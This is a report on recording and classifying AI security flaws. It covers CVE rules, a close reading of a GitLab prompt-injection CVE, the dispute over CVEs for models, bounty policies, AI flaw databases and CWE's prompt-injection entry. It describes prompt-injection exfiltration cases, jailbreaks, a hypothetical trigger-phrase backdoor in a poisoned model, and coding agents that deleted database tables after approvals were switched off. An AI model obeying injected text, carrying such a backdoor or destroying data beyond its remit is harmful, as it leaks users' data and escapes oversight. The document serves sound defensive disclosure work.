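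To publish a CVE record, the CNA must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the vulnerability's type or cause, describe it in English and link to another public source. The record cannot be the only place where the vulnerability is first disclosed. If the product exists only as a hosted service, the record must carry a tag saying so. The CNA should publish the record within 24 hours of making the identifier public and must do so within 72. After that, its Root can have a CNA of last resort publish it instead. If someone else reveals the identifier first, the 72-hour limit is only a recommendation.

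A CNA should correct a published record when something important changes, such as a fix becoming available. It can also split one record into several or merge duplicates. An outsider who notices a mistake normally has to persuade the CNA to correct it. A Top-Level Root can ask the Secretariat to make the change instead, but only in urgent cases.

Anyone may dispute the existence of a vulnerability, the assignment of an identifier or the content of a record. The parties should try to settle the matter before starting the formal procedure. If a CNA or the Secretariat marks a record as disputed, it must explain why in the record. MITRE sees more disputes after publication than before, often because the supplier had no security process or the parties communicated badly. Customers may already have acted on a wrong record by the time someone disputes it.

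A CNA must reject an identifier it never used. It may reject a published record if there was no vulnerability or if another record covers the same vulnerability, but it must explain why, which helps people who have already cited the number. When merging duplicates, it should consider which identifier the public already uses.

### When two findings are one vulnerability

Whether two flaws count as separate vulnerabilities depends mainly on whether a supplier could fix one without fixing the other. If two conditions cause harm only in combination, they count as one vulnerability. Flaws that affect several products need further rules.

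| Situation | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| Two flaws that a supplier can fix independently | One each |
| The CNA cannot tell whether they are independently fixable | One |
| Several products contain the same vulnerable code | One, shared by all the products |
| Several products have the same mistake in separate code | One per product |
| The CNA cannot tell whether the products share the code | One per product |
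| Products misuse a function or specification that has a secure use | One per vulnerable product |
| The function or specification has no secure use | One |
| The CNA cannot tell whether there is a secure use | One per vulnerable product |

Suppose 300 companies build agents on the same framework, and the framework's file tool lets requests reach files outside their permitted folder. All 300 agents share the faulty code, so the flaw gets one CVE identifier. If the framework's supplier is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), a company that discovers the flaw in its own agent must notify the supplier and let it assign the identifier. The company's later update to the framework does not count as a new vulnerability, and its advisory should cite the existing identifier.

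The record only has to name one affected product, which may well be the framework. A customer who searches the CVE list for the office assistant by name might find nothing, even though the assistant is vulnerable. To find the flaw, the customer needs a list of the assistant's components, and many suppliers of hosted agents don't publish one.

If the framework instead offers a safe way to run commands and 12 of the companies use it unsafely, each of those 12 agents gets its own identifier. The CVE list would then show 12 vulnerabilities rather than one, although the single flaw in the earlier case affected 25 times as many products. Likewise, the request-forgery flaw that Google, JPMorgan and others fixed in their MCP servers should have several identifiers if they wrote the faulty code separately, but only one if they all took it from the same library.

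Vulnerabilities involving poisoned tool descriptions in MCP are harder to count. If a client can use descriptions safely, for instance by pinning them and showing them to the user in full, each client that fails to do so has its own vulnerability. If no client can safely put a third party's description into a model's prompt, there is a single vulnerability in the protocol. A CNA that is unsure which case applies should assign separate CVE IDs.

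Microsoft's separate identifiers for the three ReLeak attacks on Copilot fit the test, since blocking one route for leaking data left the others open. EchoLeak got past several defences in the same product but received only one identifier. CNAs have a lot of discretion over how many identifiers to assign, so a supplier's number of CVE records is a poor measure of how insecure its products are.

GitLab's records include two similar flaws that needed separate identifiers, CVE-2024-4099 and CVE-2024-3303. GitLab describes the first as a flaw in how an AI feature read content, which could have let an attacker hide a prompt injection. The same researcher reported both flaws. GitLab version 17.4.1 fixed the first but was still vulnerable to the second.

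### Reading CVE-2024-3303

CVE-2024-3303 is a flaw in GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, which is a bug or task entry that only certain people may read. GitLab reserved the identifier on April 4, 2024, released the fix on February 12, 2025, and published the record the next day. That was within, or close to, the 24 hours recommended by the rules then in force, version 4.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024).

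**Affected versions.** The flaw affected versions from 16.0 up to 17.6.5, from 17.7 up to 17.7.4, and from 17.8 up to 17.8.2, not including the last version in each range. There are three ranges because GitLab was maintaining three release series and issued a fix for each. The description limits the flaw to the Enterprise Edition, but the machine-readable product field says only "GitLab". A scanner that used only this field could raise a false alarm for the free Community Edition. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) narrowed the product to the Enterprise Edition, and Debian's *CVE-2024-3303* marks the Linux distribution's GitLab package as unaffected because the flaw is limited to that edition.

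GitLab classified the weakness as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", which means that the product built a prompt from outside text without adequately preventing that text from acting as instructions. NVD's entry, as reproduced on the page *CVE-2024-3303* (2025) by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists the weakness type as "noinfo". Someone counting prompt-injection flaws from NVD's own classifications would therefore miss this one.

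The record's references link to GitLab's internal issue and to a report on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay people who find flaws. GitLab labelled both as requiring permission to view. The record does not link to GitLab's public advisory, although the current rules require a CNA to include the most freely available reference. GitLab normally opens such issues to the public 30 days after a fix, so the internal issue may have become public later.

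**Severity.** GitLab scored the flaw at 6.4 under CVSS version 3.1, which combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much harm a successful attack does. The assessor answers a series of questions by picking from a few fixed options, each with a set number. GitLab and NVD picked different options for two of the questions.

| What the assessor rates | GitLab | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (*AV*): how close the attacker must be | Network, 0.85 | Network, 0.85 |
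| Attack complexity (*AC*): whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | High, 0.44 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required (*PR*): what access the attacker needs first | Low, 0.62 | Low, 0.62 |
| User interaction (*UI*): whether someone else must do something | Required, 0.62 | Required, 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (*C*): how much the attacker can read | High, 0.56 | High, 0.56 |
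| Integrity (*I*): how much the attacker can change | High, 0.56 | None, 0 |
| Availability (*A*): how much the attacker can disrupt | None, 0 | None, 0 |
| Final score | 6.4 | 5.7 |

A further rating, scope, records whether the harm crosses into a system under separate control. Both assessors answered no, and in that case the formulas are:

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*))

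The score is the sum, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. GitLab's answers give 1.18 + 5.18 = 6.36, which becomes 6.4. NVD's give 2.07 + 3.60 = 5.67, which becomes 5.7.

The two scores are close only because the disagreements partly cancel out. GitLab rated the attack as harder to carry out but more harmful than NVD did. Combining NVD's view of the difficulty with GitLab's view of the harm gives 7.3, which is High on the usual scale, while the opposite combination gives 4.8, near the bottom of Medium. NVD's integrity rating better fits the published description, which mentions only reading a private issue. GitLab may have had an unpublished reason for its rating.

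A separate statistical model called EPSS estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited in the next 30 days, which CVSS does not do. In September 2026, EPSS estimated that chance at about 0.4% for this flaw.

GitLab thanks a researcher with the username joaxcar, who reported the flaw through its HackerOne programme. The rules allow credit in a separate field, but not in the description. Credit rewards the finder and shows that the report came from outside the company.

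**Decision data.** About six hours after publication, CISA added three values from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The board allows certain organisations to add such information to other CNAs' records. SSVC uses a decision tree, not a score, to help an organisation choose how urgently to act.

- Exploitation was "none", meaning that CISA had no evidence of attacks or of a public demonstration.
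- Automatable was "no", meaning that an attacker could not reliably automate the attack against many targets.
- Technical impact was "total", meaning that a successful attack would give full control of the vulnerable component or reveal all its information.

The record contains only some of the inputs to a decision, because a company still has to add how much it depends on its GitLab server. The value "total" is hard to reconcile with a description that mentions the contents of one private issue. The value for exploitation may also be out of date. CISA's entry still has the values from the first day, but NVD later labelled GitLab's issue as containing an exploit, without the warning about permissions, which suggests that a demonstration became public.

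The record omits which AI feature or model was involved, how the attacker's text reached the prompt, and what the victim had to do. A company that had switched off some of GitLab's AI features could not tell from the record whether it was exposed. The record also omits why ten months passed between reservation and publication, and whether anyone stole data during that time. GitLab added in its advisory that its hosted service already had the fix, but did not say how long that service had been vulnerable.

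The record also does not describe what GitLab changed. Customers had reason to care whether the company had removed the AI feature's access to private issues or only improved a filter. eSecurity Planet's *Multiple GitLab Vulnerabilities Allow Prompt Injection and Data Theft* describes a later flaw, in versions 17.9 and above, that again let hidden instructions in comments expose private issues.

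## Which AI flaws qualify for a CVE, and where the others are recorded

GitLab's flaw clearly belonged in the CVE list because it let an attacker read a private issue. Many findings about AI products are harder to place. A user may talk a chatbot into giving advice that its developer trained it to refuse, or a researcher may work out whether a patient's record was in a model's training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) mentions only one entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, as of September 2022, about a flaw in a machine learning model. An attacker could extract a copy of the spam-filtering model in Proofpoint's email protection and use it to get messages past the filter.

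### The CVE Program's guidance

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) show that a new AI working group had to draft its charter that August. By December the group had 30 members and had written a survey on which AI flaws should get identifiers. One board member considered the matter urgent because outside organisations might otherwise shape the scope.

The survey asked members about specific cases and produced "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025). Even people who had volunteered to work on the subject disagreed about which flaws deserved a CVE. They were also still defining their terms, including the difference between a model and a system. That difference matters because "the model leaked data" can refer to the model itself, which is a file of numbers, or to the whole service built around it.

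The group published its guidance as a blog post on February 18, 2025. According to the CVE Program's minutes from January, the board wanted community comments before it issued anything formal. The post therefore helps CNAs interpret the existing rules but does not change them.

*No CVE, no problem?*, Keller's post for the security company Zafran, summarises the group's main distinction. A prompt injection that only gets past a detector generally does not qualify for a CVE, but one that produces a familiar security weakness, such as hidden functionality or exposure of personal data, can. Whether a flaw qualifies depends on what the attacker gains, so it matters little that the attack used ordinary language instead of code.

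In October 2025 the group showed the board a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. According to that month's CVE Program minutes, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The board also supported publishing case studies, which would probably help more than another definition, given the survey results.

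### Three cases

Suppose a stranger's email makes the office assistant send out the supplier contract. The flaw qualifies for a CVE, as EchoLeak and GitLab's flaw did, because the company has lost confidential data. The record should name the assistant rather than the model, because the assistant's vendor can add a check on outgoing messages itself, even if it bought the model from another company.

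Suppose an employee persuades the assistant to write something its developer has forbidden. This is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to drop its developer's restrictions. Bypassing a safeguard to get text does not by itself qualify for a CVE. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports that Google similarly excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". If the same trick made the assistant open the salary list, the missing access check would qualify. The test does not measure importance, since a jailbreak that produces instructions for making a weapon could do far more harm than a leaked contract.

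Poisoned training data is the hardest of the three. An attacker might tamper with the data so that the model sends out files whenever an email contains a certain phrase. "Hidden functionality" describes such a backdoor well, yet Keller writes that model poisoning typically gets no CVE. The decision should depend partly on whether there is a specific product to name. If the supplier shipped the poisoned model in release 4.1, a record could name that release and customers could replace it. There is a precedent in Amazon's coding extension, where a release containing an attacker's code received an identifier. A poisoned dataset on a public website has no such release, and *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) describes harmful datasets and backdoored models as historically outside the CVE Program's scope.

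### Whether a model can have a CVE of its own

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model is a mathematical system stored in a file, and that exploitable flaws are in the software that loads the file and exposes it to users. It divides proposed model CVEs into three groups: flaws in that software, supply-chain tampering, and statistical behaviour that all such models share. It argues that only the first group belongs in the CVE list.

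NVIDIA asks two questions about any proposed CVE for a model. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it? It expects the answer to both to be no in almost every case:

- If an attacker copies a model through unlimited queries, the service should have restricted access or returned less detailed output.
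- If a model reveals training data, the remedy lies in privacy techniques and monitoring across the whole system.
- If an altered image or a jailbreak produces the wrong output, the application should have detected the input or limited its effects.
- If loading a model file runs hostile code, the file format or the loading software is at fault.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for deliberate poisoning that leaves a reproducible backdoor in a particular set of weights, the numbers that make up a model. Even then, it often prefers supply-chain checks. Its position does not exempt its own products, since its Triton Inference Server, which runs models for other programs, has received CVEs.

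NVIDIA supports its view by comparing a model to a database under SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the flaw is in the application that passes on an unsafe query. But a language model has no equivalent of parameterised queries. This difference matters because the CVE counting rules depend on whether a component has a secure use, and placing every injection flaw in the application assumes that a model has one. That assumption is plausible for an assistant that asks before it sends anything, but less plausible for one that has to summarise a hostile email truthfully.

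The answer to the second question is also less obvious than NVIDIA suggests. The public competition showed that models differ widely in how easily outsiders can hijack them. If version 5.1 of a model followed instructions hidden in images and version 5.0 did not, customers would have good reason to want an identifier for that change.

Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, wants AI security risks to be catalogued and given identifiers within established systems such as CVE. It also supports the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center that the White House proposed in July 2025, through which operators of critical infrastructure could exchange warnings. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues had already called for specialised AI security reporting in *Mind the Gap* (2024), and they expected agents to increase the need for it.

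A catalogue is easiest to justify for poisoned files. Each file has a fingerprint, so a company could search its servers for a listed model and delete it. Flaws in a model's behaviour are much harder to catalogue, because the cataloguers have to decide whether two jailbreaks with different wording are one entry or two, and whether a retrained model still has the problem.

### Flaws that neither side handles easily

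Under the CVE rules, CNAs assign identifiers even to flaws that have no fix. NVIDIA's description of CVEs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses" would exclude these flaws, but customers can act on them without a patch by switching off a feature or replacing a poisoned model. NVIDIA's argument is stronger for weaknesses that every language model shares. A record saying that models can confuse data with instructions would apply to thousands of products and never be resolved. An AI-specific identifier would have the same problem, so these weaknesses fit better in a taxonomy of attacks such as NIST's.

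An attack may also succeed only some of the time. Suppose three in a hundred hostile emails get the office assistant to send a file. NVIDIA's approach works well here because, whenever the model requests it, release 4.1 sends the file without asking. A tester can reproduce that flaw reliably, and the supplier can show that release 4.2 has fixed it. If the harm is a false summary, however, there may be no faulty step outside the model. A record would then need a success rate, and in the hijacking tests those rates depended heavily on the attacker. A CVE record lists versions as affected or unaffected, which doesn't suit a model whose new version fails less often but still fails. An AI-specific record could include the rate, but it would mean little unless everyone tested in the same way.

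Some flaws are in hosted services, which the supplier fixes without customers doing anything. Both sides of the dispute could accept a CVE for such a flaw, since it may well be in an application. NVIDIA's emphasis on helping users fix things is a reason not to issue one, but customers have other uses for a record. For example, a company that learns its assistant was vulnerable in March can check what it sent that month. In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing CVEs for cloud flaws that need no customer action, and Google followed later that year. The CVE board worried in December that other CNAs might misunderstand what this required of them. A new catalogue would not ensure that these flaws are recorded, because it would still depend on suppliers to report flaws that only they and the finder know about.

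On April 29, 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance announced that its CSAI Foundation had become a CNA for agentic AI, which allows it to assign CVE identifiers. According to *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers* (Dumbris, 2026), it is the first CNA whose scope is specifically AI infrastructure, and that scope explicitly includes MCP servers. This could help with servers whose developers have never heard of a CNA. It does not change what qualifies for a CVE, so it remains unclear whether a jailbreak counts.

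### OpenAI's assignment policy

OpenAI (2025) published its CVE assignment policy on November 20, 2025. It is a CNA for its own products and services, while the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* concerns AI companies that find flaws in other suppliers' software. OpenAI's policy covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, data or distributed software, and that were discovered outside its standard internal security processes. Its list of CVEs will therefore not show how many flaws its own staff found.

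| Type of report | Treatment under the policy |
|---|---|
| An important, exploitable flaw in software that OpenAI distributes | Generally gets a CVE |
| A flaw on OpenAI's servers | Generally gets no CVE |
| A misconfiguration, an extra layer of protection or an informational finding | Gets no CVE |
| A jailbreak, hallucination or policy bypass | Outside the policy; OpenAI directs it to separate safety channels |

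The exclusion of safety reports broadly agrees with the working group's test. It also helps reporters, because a team that repairs login systems may not be the right one to assess a dangerous answer. But the boundary could be unclear when a "policy bypass" exposes data, because the policy's general definition would cover the exposure and its list of exclusions could cover the method. Judging the bypass by its result, as the working group recommends, would avoid sending the report to the wrong team.

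The treatment of server flaws probably matters more for agents. ShadowLeak sent data from OpenAI's own servers, and a similar flaw would generally get no CVE identifier under this policy. Keller mentions seven ChatGPT issues that could leak personal data and says they have no CVEs because they concern system behaviour rather than a discrete defect. But exposure of personal data can qualify under the guidance that Keller summarises. A simpler explanation may be that ChatGPT is a hosted service.

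The result is that comparable flaws leave different public traces. Microsoft gave EchoLeak an identifier even though customers had nothing to install.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and asks finders not to publish while it works on a fix. It lists its public CVEs on its Trust Portal, each with a link to an advisory.

### What other AI companies accept

Some flaws in software that Anthropic's customers install also have CVE identifiers. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) cites CVE-2025-55284, a flaw in how Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for confirmation. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists another Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-21852, which could leak data and is fixed by updating to version 2.0.65. As with other software, customers can use these records to check whether their installed version is affected.

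Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI companies from lists by the research firm Gartner. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, 40% paid for valid reports through a bug bounty, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific issues. They also counted how often the policies that mentioned AI accepted or excluded different types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
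|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is close to the CVE guidance, with data access at one end and unwanted text near the other. Companies especially want reports of model extraction, which NVIDIA would attribute to the surrounding service. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies want these reports because the model is their intellectual property.

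The companies' reasons for excluding findings also resemble the arguments over CVEs. Seven companies described some reported behaviour as expected, and eight wanted more evidence of harm. Five excluded findings that testers could not reproduce; Meta, for example, rejects those that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Two mentioned that patching was impossible, including OpenAI, which said some issues "cannot be fixed directly".

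A bounty can cover findings that would never get a CVE. Anthropic invites reports on model safety and has run an invitation-only bounty for them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack in its AI bounty and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found that, of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used their ordinary price scale, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most comparable traditional flaws, and four paid less.

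These policies date from August 2025 or earlier and have been changing quickly, with at least twenty companies making AI-related changes in 2024. The 36% without a reporting channel are probably a bigger problem than any disagreement over jailbreaks, because a researcher who finds a data leak at one of them has nobody obvious to tell.

### How many CVEs concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of several AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. The system had an actor-critic design, in which one part proposed a classification and another criticised it. It sorted each CVE as unrelated to AI, as a traditional flaw in the AI supply chain, or as "Adversarial AI", meaning an attack on the AI itself. It then matched the last group to the classes in NIST's 2025 taxonomy.

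| Category | Share of CVEs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

About two thirds of the AI-related CVEs were traditional flaws. This is only weak evidence for NVIDIA's view that vulnerabilities sit in the software around models, because if CNAs rarely accept flaws in models, the list will contain few of them however common they are. The same selection could also explain why some classes in NIST's taxonomy had little coverage.

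Classification errors could also change the totals considerably, because almost 126,000 of the CVEs have nothing to do with AI. If the system wrongly labelled 0.5% of those as AI-related, it would add about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the adversarial category contains. Missed cases would make the count too low. The abstract gives no error rate, so the totals are best treated as rough estimates. Maugeri recommends using full advisories and more advanced models in future work, since the short text of a CVE record often leaves out how an attack involved the AI.

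Other counts differ far more than classification errors would explain. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025), which looked narrowly at AI frameworks and their implementations, found four AI-related CVEs in 2024 and thirteen in 2025 up to the time of writing. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counted 2,130 in 2025, up 34.6% from the year before. That implies about 3,700 over two years, well above Maugeri's total for a longer period. A headline about a surge in AI vulnerabilities is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts every flaw in any product that uses AI.

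### Where other findings go

A supplier's advisory is the most direct place for a customer to look, since it can describe a fix even when there is no CVE. The Salesforce flaws used in the SalesBleed attack had no CVE identifiers, but Salesforce and the researchers could still publish what had happened. But advisories are scattered over many websites, and a supplier can decide not to write one. A bug bounty report may never become public. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish such reports or share them with competitors whose models could have the same flaw.

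Several organisations accept reports about any company's AI. The table compares four of them, using Longpre and colleagues' survey of reporting forms from mid-2025.

| Organisation | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Passes reports to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University | Security vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities and other AI flaws | 9 | No | Yes |
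| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 | Yes | No |

A researcher who wants a flaw fixed in several companies' products should probably start with the CERT Coordination Center, which specialises in bringing suppliers together. The two databases are better for keeping a public record.

AVID, run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, comes closest to a CVE list for AI. Each vulnerability gets an identifier and a short description, and the categories include ethics and performance as well as security. A biased model could therefore have an entry even if nobody had attacked it. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found only 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. That count excludes reports, a second type of entry that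 AVID publishes. The list had no newer vulnerability entries by March 2026, so it is of little use to somebody checking a current agent. AVID also concentrates on flaws from a model's development and does not cover deployment, where most of an agent's connections appear.

The AI Incident Database records harm and has a much larger collection. Journalists, users and researchers submit cases, and reviewers check each one by hand and categorise it. Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents dated up to December 2024 and linked 320 of them to 47 of the companies in their study. They found that most public incidents concerned unsafe content, whereas companies' disclosure policies concentrated on technical flaws. The database is therefore a suitable place to record a chatbot's harmful advice. It is less likely to include a data leak that a researcher reported and the supplier fixed before it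 harmed anyone. Its descriptions of harm also may not specify which release a customer should avoid.

Because these systems ask for different details, someone who finds the same flaw in five companies' models may have to fill in several forms. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce this work. A finder answers at least six questions and can send the resulting machine-readable report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on the design, and testers used early versions to report real flaws. The team has not yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and suppliers can still choose not to publish the reports they receive.

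Some exposures don't belong in a public database because they exist only in one company's setup. Salomon and colleagues at Bluebear Security describe three developers who ran coding agents with approvals switched off and with credentials that could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in those databases. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so no production data was lost, but no control would have stopped an agent from deleting an important table.

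No supplier could patch this, since each product worked as documented. Salomon and colleagues propose that the company keep its own record of the exposure, with an owner, the affected agents and evidence that somebody has closed it. Closing it would mean giving the agents read-only access by default and requiring separate approval before they change a production database. Closing the alert about a deleted table would not be enough, because an agent might do something else with the same access during its next task.

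## How CWE and MITRE ATLAS classify causes and attack techniques

A CVE record covers one flaw in one product, so it is little help to a developer who wants to know whether other agents have the same kind of flaw, or to a security team that wants to know how an attacker would use the flaw. MITRE maintains a catalogue for each purpose. CWE sorts flaws by the mistake behind them, and ATLAS sorts attacks by what the attacker does.

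### Levels of abstraction in CWE

CWE arranges weaknesses in a tree with four levels because people can describe the same mistake broadly or narrowly. A broad description such as "the product mishandles outside input" covers thousands of flaws but gives a developer little to act on. Naming one function in one programming language makes the description easy to act on, but it then applies to few products. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* distinguishes the lower three levels by how many "dimensions" an entry specifies, such as the behaviour, the resource and the technology involved.

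| Level | What an entry typically specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The most abstract description of a mistake | CWE-707, improper neutralization |
| Class | One or two dimensions, usually without naming a technology | CWE-77, command injection |
| Base | Two or three dimensions, with enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent the mistake | CWE-1427, prompt injection |
| Variant | Three to five dimensions, usually for one language or technology | CWE-95, running outside input as program code |

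Neutralization here means making outside input harmless before it reaches a component that might treat it as a command. CWE-1427 is a child of CWE-77, so MITRE treats a prompt as a kind of command to the model.

Weaknesses can also form a chain, in which one makes the next reachable. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the entry for CWE-1427, gives the example of a framework in which prompt injection let an attacker make the service fetch any web address (server-side request forgery). A CVE record for such a flaw can list both weaknesses.

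Base is a preferred level of CWE entry for classifying CVE records. CWE also has groups and views, which collect related weaknesses for browsing, and MITRE prohibits using them to classify a vulnerability.

### How CWE-1427 came about

CWE received proposals for a prompt injection entry more than a year before it published one. The users Manjesh24 and JosephTLucas submitted them in March and August 2023 through the Content Development Repository, where CWE handles community proposals. In June 2024, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian made the submission that became the entry. CWE's AI Working Group then commented on many parts of it over several meetings, and MITRE published it in version 4.16 on November 19, 2024, crediting all of them.

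Twenty months passed between the first proposal and publication. Some of that time was probably spent deciding what the mistake was, since everybody could already describe the attack. A hardware entry that MITRE published in October 2026 also took a lot of work. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), 26 people from chip companies, universities and government worked on its scope, examples and relationship to existing entries. They used AI to draft some of the text, and experts edited it.

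MITRE has revised CWE-1427 four times since publication. It updated the references in September 2025, added real cases that December, placed the entry in the new AI groups in April 2026, and changed the worked examples in October. The entry is still marked "Incomplete", which in CWE means it may lack important elements.

The entry's advice on prevention needs more work. MITRE rates sanitising user input as highly effective, and building prompts that separate input from the developer's instructions as moderately effective. The "High" rating for sanitisation makes sense for the entry's original example, an application that asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE entries, because the application can reject anything that isn't "CWE-" followed by a number. It would be a mistake to rely on that rating for an office assistant that reads email, because an email can contain any text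 and the assistant has no such test for it. Microsoft's filters failed against both EchoLeak and ReLeak.

MITRE's advice on testing is better. It recommends repeating the tests whenever the model changes and running each one several times, because an injection that fails once may succeed the next time.

### The AI view in version 4.20

CWE 4.20, released on April 30, 2026, added a view that groups 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses. MITRE intended it partly for customers, who can use it to ask suppliers about minimum expectations. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists four of the 17.

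| Entry | The mistake | How it might appear in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | The product does not detect or handle input altered to make a recognition system misclassify it | An altered scan makes the assistant file an invoice as a receipt |
| CWE-1426 | The product does not check a generative model's output well enough against its security, content or privacy policy | The software sends any message that the model writes |
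| CWE-1427 | The product builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell outside input from the developer's instructions | A stranger's email goes into the prompt and the model obeys it |
| CWE-1434 | The product runs a generative model with settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs | A setting that makes output more random leads the model to invent file names |

The other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses. Command injection, path traversal, server-side request forgery and unsafe deserialisation, the four old flaws found in agents' tools, are all included. So are missing authorization and execution with unnecessary privileges. MITRE lists "Excessive Agency", OWASP's name for a similar risk, as another term for execution with unnecessary privileges.

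MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* includes three of the four AI-specific entries, including the one for prompt injection, although it is meant to collect weaknesses that are also frequent in products without AI. Adding up the two groups therefore counts those three entries twice and gives 20 weaknesses instead of 17.

None of the 17 deals specifically with long-term memory, tool descriptions or messages between agents. A supplier can stretch CWE-1427 to cover a poisoned memory, since the hostile text eventually enters a prompt. But the mistake a developer could correct may well happen earlier, when the software saves a stranger's claim without recording who made it. One of CWE's older entries about trusting data from the wrong source might describe that mistake better.

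### Telling an attack from a weakness

A CWE entry has to state what the developer did wrong, which is often difficult for AI. "Memory poisoning", for example, describes what an attacker does. In a note on the new view, MITRE says that people still struggle to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit. It says the AI Working Group has discussed this many times, and that much of the latest research has been about attacks or how AI systems are built, while research on weaknesses is at an early stage.

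Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, so everyone can agree that the developer's mistake is not using them. Prompt injection has no equivalent remedy. "Improper neutralization" is therefore an awkward name for it, because it suggests that the developer could have neutralised the input properly. If nobody can do that reliably for free text, the avoidable mistake is something else, such as giving the assistant access to files it didn't need or letting it send messages unchecked. CWE has entries for both of these mistakes.

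MITRE thinks AI researchers put too much emphasis on the division between instructions and data. CWE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it comes from the design, the code, the configuration or the training data. A model that follows instructions from untrusted sources can therefore have a weakness even if nobody can identify a faulty line of code, but this definition doesn't help a developer decide what to change.

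In the entry for CWE-1427, MITRE lists "prompt injection" only as an "attack-oriented term", which people use for attacks that exploit this weakness or others. MITRE advises analysts to consider a different entry if the real problem is a jailbreak, a secret that the developer put in the prompt, or a prompt built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted. It notes that the last of these may occur with indirect prompt injection. The CWE entry that people know as "prompt injection" may therefore be the wrong one for a hostile email that the office assistant reads.

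### What version 5.0 changed

CWE 5.0, released on October 28, 2026, mostly changed how MITRE records information about weaknesses. MITRE renamed "categories" as "groupings" because people kept confusing them with classes. Each entry can now list its dimensions explicitly, and a new type of link shows that two weaknesses overlap. Some of the changes break software that reads the catalogue, so MITRE also released version 4.21 that day, with parallel content in the old format.

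The change most directly relevant to AI is a new set of lifecycle phases, which CWE entries use to show when a mistake can enter a product and when somebody can detect it. Earlier versions took their phases from ordinary software development, such as design, implementation and configuration. Version 5.0 adds phases for AI and hardware. CWE-1427 now uses the label "AI: Training" for the note that a developer may introduce the weakness by training a model without hostile examples, and "AI: Prompting" for two of its detection methods. A company that buys its model can use these labels to separate what it can fix from what it has to ask its supplier about.

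Version 5.0 also added 16 weaknesses, but apparently none that MITRE considers specific to AI. When MITRE links two entries, its change report for the release lists a relationship change for both. The report lists none for the AI-specific grouping, so the grouping gained no members. It also lists none for the four weaknesses in the grouping, so none of them gained a more specific child or an overlap link. One of the 16 could still concern AI if MITRE left it out of the grouping, though that would be an odd omission.

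The relationships of the general weaknesses grouping did change. MITRE may have added one or more of the new entries to it, or some older ones. The three AI-specific entries are evidently still in it, because removing them would have changed their own relationships too.

In September 2026 MITRE announced a new special interest group on weaknesses across software, hardware and AI. It will hold monthly meetings for core members and quarterly workshops for everyone else. The group is open to outsiders, and people who want an entry for memory poisoning could argue for it there.

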